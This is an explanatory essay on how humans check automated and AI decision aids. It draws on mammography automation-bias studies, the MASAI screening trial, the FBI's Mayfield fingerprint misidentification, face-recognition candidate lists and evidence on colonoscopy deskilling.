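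Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones, all with fictitious names and records, to the ordinary screening work of a US hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours.

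| | In the clinic (about 1% cancer) | In the laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to someone ready to see them.

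The values of c, calculated from the published error rates, show that the radiologists needed less evidence in the laboratory. But a change in criterion may not explain the whole difference, because d′ was also higher there. If only the criterion had changed, finding 88% of the cancers would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 42%. With 50 cancers, the differences in d′ and in false alarms could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence changed readers' confidence but not their ability to tell cancers from normal images.

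The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. The researchers couldn't have run a fairer comparison, because radiologists would notice immediately if half their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of cases would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

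The effect may be worse for unusual tumours. Players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the same article, the psychologist Stephen Mitroff points out that a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer as a whole.

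### The arithmetic of rare errors

A checker's flags are also less reliable when errors are rare. Ruth, the imaginary checker from the introduction to signal detection, flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If she checks 10,000 outputs and 1% are wrong, she catches 80 of the 100 errors but also flags 990 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Only 80 of her 1,070 flags, or 7.5%, mark actual errors.

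| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

Ruth distinguishes errors from correct outputs equally well in every row. But in the third row, more than nine in ten of her flags are false alarms, so whoever has to deal with them will probably ask her to be more selective. If she tightens her criterion until she flags only 1% of correct outputs, and her d′ stays at 2.12, she will catch about 42 errors instead of 80. About 30% of her flags will then be real, but she will miss more than half the errors.

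Screening programmes face the same choice. About a third of the women Dutch radiologists recall have cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the Dutch programme would have recalled about 87,000 healthy women in 2024 instead of 13,700. US radiologists recall about 10% of the women they screen, which Gommers attributes partly to fear of legal trouble over a missed cancer.

AI software divides mammograms into a marked group, where cancer is more common, and an unmarked group, where it is rarer. Suppose ten of 1,000 women have cancer, and the software marks eight of the cancers and 50 of the 990 normal mammograms. Cancer is then present in 14% of the marked mammograms (8 of 58) and 0.2% of the unmarked ones (2 of 942). A radiologist who knows this has good reason to look closely at the marked mammograms and be sceptical of anything suspicious in the others. This will usually save time and avoid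 false alarms, but it will also make the two cancers that the software missed harder to catch. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the prevalence effect.

### How far wrong scores pull readers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear measurement of how wrong AI advice affects people reading mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from no sign of cancer to highly suspicious. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

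| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice. Right advice presumably helped some readers, so the gap is larger than the harm wrong advice would do compared with no advice. A wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. For example, a radiologist who picks "benign finding" instead of "no finding" is wrong, but neither rating leads to further tests.

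*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. The AI was also wrong in 30% of the cases after the first ten. Radiologists who use a real system for months might trust it less if it is wrong that often, or more if it is usually right.

The direction of the AI's error matters too. Inexperienced readers in this experiment were more likely than the others to follow the software when it suggested too high a category. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar pattern for scans of blood vessels in the brain. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced doctors called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the mark. Very experienced doctors did so in 19 of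 30 readings with or without it.

### Cancers the AI leaves unmarked

Experience seems to protect readers less when the AI misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 normal cases that it wrongly marked.

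The median detection rate for the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI's wrong marks did no harm on the 14 normal cases, of which readers correctly passed 21% without AI and 39% with it. One explanation is that the software attached a suspicion score to every mark, and readers may have taken low scores as a sign that there was little to worry about. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, but only two did with it.

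If so, readers using the AI missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms for the same reason: they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. The readers also struggled with many of these cases before they saw any AI output, wrongly flagging 79% of the normal ones, which suggests that mammograms the software misreads are often hard for people too.

Readers' eye movements changed less than their detection rate. When readers examined mammograms with cancers the AI had missed, their eyes paused 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference of about one pause every half minute. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers missed lesions because they searched less. A difference this small could explain the fall in detection only if the lost pauses would often have landed on the tumour. Readers may also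 have looked at the tumour and dismissed it. Similarly, many medical students prescribed a dangerous drug after opening the entry that described the danger.

A larger eye-tracking experiment shows how the same habit can be useful. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI. With AI, their eyes covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the area of the tumour instead of 4.4. They were also more likely to rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random normal one (97% of the time, up from 93%). Looking at less of the breast is efficient if the AI has marked the right place, but it makes a reader less likely to find a tumour somewhere else.

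In the test by Taib and colleagues, 14 of the 20 cases in which the AI found no cancer did have one. In a clinic, the figure would be more like two in 940. Relaxing when the AI found nothing was therefore a mistake in this test, but it would rarely lead readers to miss a cancer at work. The experiment is good evidence that readers who use the AI miss more of the cancers it misses than they would without it. It can't show how many more cancers a screening programme would miss as a result, and the readers had little previous experience with the software.

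### Reading before or after the AI

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, as the easiest protection against wrong advice. His own experiment offers surprisingly little support for this, though it seems sensible given how persuasive wrong advice is.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes that experiment. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the software. The rounds were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category. For half of these cases, the radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and for the other half they saw it afterwards.

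| | AI rating shown first | AI rating shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong rating, no heatmap | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Followed the wrong rating, with heatmap | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Without heatmaps, whether readers saw the AI's advice before or after answering made a difference of four readings out of 180. But the two columns measure slightly different things. When the AI came second, the researchers counted only readers who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, which excluded anyone who was wrong from the start. If the first answers were right 86% of the time, as they were on the unaltered cases, readers abandoned about 39% of their correct answers. Answering first therefore did not stop readers from abandoning correct answers, but it does leave a record of their original answer, so a hospital can see when the AI changed a correct decision.

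*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, examines why trainees changed their ratings or their confidence when they saw the AI's result after their own reading. They changed ratings sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes just because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Extra confidence can't correct a mistake unless the trainee also looks at the image again.

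The heatmaps appear to have halved the number of wrong ratings that readers followed. But the researchers altered the ratings by hand and probably left the heatmaps as the software produced them, so a reader could notice that the two didn't match. When software makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may support the mistake. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows which parts of the image the software used but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. Readers had also seen every mammogram twice before the heatmap round, which always came last.

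A stricter way to protect the human reading is to hide the AI's result from the radiologist doing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could add cases to the discussion, but it could not lead the first two readers to dismiss a case they found suspicious.

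### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can improve screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with high scores, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

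| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly passed | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading. This is because about 90% of mammograms went to one reader, so 1,000 women needed about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000.

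The trial mainly aimed to check that AI did not leave more cancers to appear between screenings (interval cancers). The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the true effect could be zero. Most of the rise in the detection rate therefore comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening. Some of these would probably have been found at the next screening anyway, and a few might never have caused harm. But the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in the early "in situ" kind, so the extra detections are harder to dismiss as harmless.

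*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar results from other countries. With AI, German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.7, and Danish radiologists found 8.2 instead of 7.0 and raised fewer false alarms. These programmes did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

### Checking the AI and dividing the work

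In MASAI, the AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms and determined how many radiologists would read each one, with a minimum of one. A radiologist could accept or reject the marks. Radiologists don't check the number of readers case by case, because nobody calls in another reader to find out whether one was enough.

Sorting works well because it sends the second reader to the mammograms where cancer is most likely. But a cancer the AI scores too low gets the least checking, because only one radiologist reads the mammogram and the AI hasn't marked the cancer on it. If each radiologist independently misses 30% of a certain kind of tumour, removing the second reader raises the share missed from 9% to 30%, even if the first reads as carefully as before.

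Having AI sort the mammograms first doesn't do much to reduce the prevalence effect either. Wolfe calculates that if cancer is present in 0.4% of mammograms and the AI removes half of all the mammograms, cancer would still be present in only 0.8% of the rest (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

These findings are consistent with the MASAI results, because a team can find more cancers even if its human members catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 85 of the tumours. The detection rates for the 15 it misses, 71% and 39%, come from the experiment by Taib and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

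| | Readers without AI | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 85 the AI marks | 70 | 79 |
| Found among the 15 the AI misses | 11 | 6 |
| Total found | 81 | 85 |

The women as a group are better off with the AI, and people would be right to judge a trial of it a success. But the readers now catch 6 of the 15 cancers the AI misses, when they would have found 11 by themselves. A hospital that looked only at the total might conclude that its radiologists reliably catch the AI's misses. It would find out otherwise if an update made the software miss 30 cancers instead of 15. Hall reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial on the experiment, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook such a change. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

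Such a test measures the software. Measuring how often radiologists catch cancers that the AI missed requires known misses in their ordinary work. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 misses. If the AI misses a cancer in two of every 1,000 mammograms, 100 misses will occur in about 50,000 screenings, and doctors may take two years to identify them. Evans and colleagues planted 100 cases in nine months at a single hospital. They suggested that their method could become a routine audit, but said it was challenging to create the false names and records and keep them out of the official files.

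## The Mayfield fingerprint error: when a second check is not independent

Fingerprint laboratories, like most European breast screening programmes, have a second expert check the first one's work. In 2004, three FBI fingerprint examiners and an outside expert all concluded that a print connected with the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. It belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian man. The US Justice Department's Inspector General interviewed about 70 people to find out what had gone wrong and published the results in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

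### From a plastic bag to an arrest

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a stolen van near one of the stations with a plastic bag of detonators inside. They sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to the FBI through Interpol.

An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features on one of the prints, such as places where a ridge ended or split in two. A computer searched for similar patterns in the FBI's databases, which held the prints of over 47 million people, and returned lists of up to 20 candidates. The fourth candidate on one list was Mayfield's left index finger, on file from an arrest in his teens. Green decided that it matched and, as was normal in the laboratory, stopped comparing the print with the other candidates.

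FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract, knew Green's conclusion when he confirmed it. Their unit chief, Michael Wieners, also agreed, though he didn't carry out a full examination. The upper left part of the print didn't match Mayfield's finger, which gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that that part came from a separate touch.

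Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other noticed the clearest sign of the error and doubted that a separate touch explained it, but he told investigators that he might only have mentioned his concerns to a colleague in passing.

The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that linked him to the bombings. On 13 April, the Spanish police laboratory reported that its own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Wieners flew to Madrid the following week to explain the match. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities but objected to the upper left part of the print, and agreed to look again. An FBI official wrote afterwards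 that the Spanish examiners all "seemed satisfied" with the identification, and the FBI told a judge much the same. Two of the Spanish officials at the meeting later denied that anyone on their side had agreed with it.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, after journalists began asking about an American suspect. The judge then ordered an independent examination. Mayfield's lawyers chose the expert, Kenneth Moses, from three names that the FBI laboratory had recommended. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spain told the FBI that it had matched the print, including the upper left part, to Daoud's right middle finger. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May but at first declared the print useless for identifying anyone. In June, its examiners agreed that the print was Daoud's.

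### Why the search found a lookalike

If detectives find a suspect through witnesses or phone records, an innocent suspect's fingerprint is very unlikely to resemble the one from the crime scene. A computer search makes such a resemblance much more likely because it returns the most similar prints in the database, even when the right one is missing, as Daoud's was.

Suppose that one finger in a billion resembles a given print closely enough to mislead an expert. The chance that a particular innocent suspect has such a finger among their ten fingers is one in 100 million. But the FBI's databases held about 470 million fingerprints, so the chance that at least one of them would mislead an expert is about 37%. An examiner should therefore demand more similarity from a candidate found by a search than from a suspect found another way. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy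 and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports that professional bodies and the dozens of laboratories it looked at didn't seem to give examiners any guidance on this.

Ten features in the Madrid print were in roughly the right places for both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. Investigators found at most eight or nine in earlier reports of lookalike prints. A fingerprint expert who had investigated complaints for a professional certification board for 14 years recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of which began with a computer search. This fits the arithmetic, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody reported how many correct identifications also began with a search.

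Two examiners who never spoke to each other could both have mistaken Daoud's print for Mayfield's, just as a blurred scan is hard for both the software and the radiologist to read.

### Working backwards from the answer

The similarity of the two fingers explains only part of what the examiners thought they saw. Green charted 15 features that the Madrid print shared with Mayfield's finger, but five of them had no counterpart on Daoud's. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that Green had started to find details in blurred parts of the print because Mayfield's finger led him to expect them there.

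The best evidence for this is the seven features that Green marked for the search before he had seen Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed his mind about the type or position of five of them, which made them fit Mayfield's print better. For four of the five, his original reading turned out to match Daoud's print.

These additions could also have removed a safeguard. The laboratory required a supervisor's written approval for any identification based on fewer than 12 points, and Green now had 15. The requirement probably would have made no difference in this case, because the supervisor would have been Wieners.

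It is harder to tell how much knowing Green's answer influenced the other examiners. Several members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought it had tainted the later examinations. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude this about Massey, who declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review.

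The Inspector General gave some weight to Moses making the same mistake, since he did not work for the FBI and had no colleagues there to offend. But Moses seems to have known the FBI's answer too. He later described when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake therefore can't show whether the prints were similar enough to fool an expert who didn't know what the FBI had concluded. The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's answer and still rejected it, so knowing it doesn't make agreement inevitable. They worked for a different laboratory, where nobody had already committed to the match.

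The laboratory's records gave little sign that verification might be weak. Wieners's unit had completed thousands of identifications since he took charge in 2001, and he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. Like a high approval rate, this record could mean either that the first examiners made almost no mistakes or that the verifiers caught almost none. Verifiers also had a reason to agree, because a disagreement went to a supervisor, who might have to decide which colleague had made an error.

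Other evidence in the case also depended on the match. When the examiners identified Mayfield, they didn't know that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They knew both by the time Spain objected. Wieners conceded that the examiners might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if the computer had found someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing machine advertisements. The FBI had learned these facts about Mayfield only because it was investigating him over the fingerprint, and the facts then made the fingerprint seem more convincing.

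### Moving the right answer down the list

Green could see how the computer had ranked its candidates. In an experiment described in a 2012 journal article, Dror and Wertheim tested whether such rankings affect examiners. They secretly added test cases to the normal work of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners. Each examiner received 160 prints of medium or low quality and had to compare each print with every candidate on a list of 10 or 20, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. Most lists did not contain the right person. In the others, the researchers placed the matching print at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

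The examiners failed to identify 27.4% of the matching prints, either ruling them out or calling them inconclusive. The rate ranged from 26% at the top to 31% near the bottom, but the differences between positions were not statistically significant. Examiners did spend significantly longer on a matching print when it was at the top. They also made more errors when they decided quickly, and a lower position made an error more likely specifically in these quick comparisons. Perhaps some examiners stopped expecting to find a match after the first candidate. The study can't show that hurrying caused the errors, since an examiner may also decide quickly because a print looks hopeless.

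Mistakes like Green's were much rarer. Examiners matched a print to the wrong person 49 times, or 12 times excluding lists on which they had declared more than one match, probably by clicking the wrong button. Most of these false matches were among the first two candidates. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to the ranking, and point out that some occurred even when the right print was further down the same list. However, the computer also puts the most similar wrong candidates at the top, so similarity could explain part of the pattern. The candidates came from a database of only about 3,000 people, which would contain few close lookalikes, so the low rate of false matches is weak evidence about a search of 47 million.

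### Choosing a face from a list

Police and passport offices use face recognition software in a similar way. The software compares a photograph with a large database and displays the most similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them matches. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants compared a photograph with eight candidates that the software had picked from a database of passport photos.

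Untrained people gave the wrong answer for about half of the lists showing adults. They sometimes missed the right person and sometimes picked the wrong one. White's 2018 UNSW article *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* reports that people chose the wrong person 40% of the time. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, with much more training, were about 20 percentage points more accurate but still made many errors.

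The task is difficult partly because people are bad at matching strangers' faces, even without a database search. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photo cards with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. A candidate list makes the task harder because the software has already removed everyone who is easy to rule out.

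In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face recognition search wrongly linked him to a man accused of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. The software had produced several candidates from security camera footage, The New York Times reported that August. Police put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and the woman picked him out, though she had described a man about eight inches shorter. Williams's phone records placed him miles away at the time of the incident. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

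Hiding the computer's answer from a witness doesn't make the witness's identification an independent check. The woman may not have known about the software, but the search had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so a witness who remembered that man's face was likely to choose Williams over the others in the line-up.

### Recording features before seeing the candidate

One remedy for working backwards is to have examiners write down what they see in a print before they look at any candidate. They can still change their minds, but they can use the record to identify features they noticed only after seeing the candidate's print and give those less weight. The evidence comes mainly from the Mayfield case, where four of Green's five changes made his reading worse, but one case can't show how often such changes are improvements.

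A search already requires the examiner to mark some features, so part of this record takes no extra work. A full record takes longer, and most of that work would be wasted because many searches find nobody. The Office of the Inspector General suggested a compromise in which examiners first glance through the candidates. If one looks promising, they set it aside and record the features of the crime scene print before making a full comparison. This saves a lot of time, but the examiner has already seen the candidate and may remember it.

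### Blind verification

In *blind verification*, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. This is difficult to arrange if laboratories send only matches for verification, because the second examiner can infer the conclusion from the request. An FBI review team proposed that one verification in each case include a decoy, and that up to 10% of these blind packages contain no match. The Inspector General objected that verifiers would know which check was blind and might be less careful with the rest. He preferred to mix non-matching pairs into a small percentage of all verifications, with someone other than the first examiner choosing them.

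These decoys are seeded errors, so they would also let a laboratory measure how many false matches its verifiers catch. But they have to be difficult, because a verifier who rejects an obviously different print might still have accepted Mayfield's. One of the Inspector General's consultants warned that close lookalikes are hard to find. Blind checking also takes staff time, especially if verifiers have to document their reasoning. The Inspector General expected the new documentation rules to slow the laboratory so much that it would need more examiners or fewer cases.

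After the error, the FBI had different examiners recheck 16 earlier identifications without knowing the original results, and they confirmed all 16. With so few cases, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%. The FBI had chosen these cases because they came from digital images, which turned out not to have caused the Mayfield error. The Inspector General recommended rechecking cases in which a computer search had identified a suspect from a single print.

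Research on face matching provides better evidence for keeping judgements separate. UNSW reports that combining the answers of one facial examiner and the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy on a test, which neither achieved alone. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people saw the system's decision before making their own. This improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that people usually find easy, and overruled many of its correct decisions. The two studies used different people and tests, so their results can't be compared directly, and a perfect score on one test doesn't mean that errors never happen.

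Blind verification can also lose its value after the check if the lab treats a disagreement as a problem to solve. The first examiner or a supervisor may persuade the verifier to agree. The Inspector General suggested that when a verifier declines to confirm a match, two new examiners should start the comparison again.

### Shuffled lists and evidence from elsewhere

Laboratories could easily hide the computer's ranking by showing candidates in random order. Dror and Wertheim do not recommend this, because the ranking is often right and helps examiners decide where to spend their time. In their second experiment, examiners missed more matches when the order was scrambled. In their third, scrambling made no significant difference. The examiners did not know the order was scrambled in either experiment, so they may have neglected candidates who appeared to rank low. An examiner who knows that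 the list is random might give each candidate equal attention, but comparing them all carefully would take longer.

None of these measures helps much if two people really do look alike. Investigators then need evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as where the suspect was at the time. Williams's height and phone records could have cleared him before his arrest. Gathering such evidence delays the arrest of guilty people and can intrude on the lives of innocent ones, as the secret searches of Mayfield's home did.

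It also helps only if investigators let it count against the match. The FBI found no record that Mayfield had left the United States. Its affidavit treated this as a reason to believe he had travelled under a false name, and then argued that he might use false documents to flee. The Inspector General found that agents had drafted the passage about false documents before they searched his home, and the fingerprint was the only support from that time that they could cite for it.

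## Loss of checking skill: colonoscopy and airline flying

Radiologists and fingerprint examiners learn their work by reading thousands of images. If software takes over most of the reading, they get less practice and may become worse at catching its mistakes. Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft and have to take over when the automation fails.

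An operator who runs a plant by hand learns to bring it to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After a long period of watching a computer do this, the operator may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Their knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

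Bainbridge noted that most people watching automated plants at the time had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors, with an average of about 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. After the software arrived, it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without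 AI in the three months before its arrival with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to it.

| | Examinations | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they started using it, though that difference could be due to chance.

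Someone who looked only at the period after AI was introduced would think that it had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before.

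### Did the doctors lose skill?

The adenoma detection rate is the share of all patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma. The hit rate is the share of patients with adenomas in whom the doctor finds one, and it is unknown because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. If 40% had them before the AI was introduced, the hit rate was 71%. If 40% still had them afterwards, the hit rate fell to 56%. But if only 31.5% did, it stayed at 71%, and the doctors were as good at finding adenomas as before.

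The mix of patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI were slightly younger than before, and more of them were men. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and doctors who hurry miss more with or without AI.

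Chance may have contributed too. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 points. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing there has changed.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much within a few months. They use this to rule out an ordinary drift in ability, but it is also a reason to doubt that the AI eroded those skills so quickly. A change in habits seems more plausible. Doctors used to software pointing out growths may search less thoroughly when it is off. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI.

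In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in almost half of their examinations, so if the AI did make them worse, regular work without it was not enough to prevent this. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

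### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
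|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so the trial doesn't rule out a loss that would matter to patients.

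Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the harm may be temporary. That would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill, since doctors could resume searching carefully once they knew that no software would help them. Even temporary harm would matter if a hospital's AI failed without warning, because its doctors would perform worst on the first day.

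A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations and found that detection without AI did not decline, and that it improved among doctors who had found the most adenomas at the start. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, also notes that the research team included developers of the software.

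Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the numbers as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team argues that the cancers, which averaged about two centimetres across, were too large for AI to have made much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers hadn't measured. If so, the researchers did not fully match the patients, which also makes the study less reassuring about doctors' skills.

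The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) investigated which of pilots' skills suffer from it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. With all the automation off, they had to work out where they were and where to go next.

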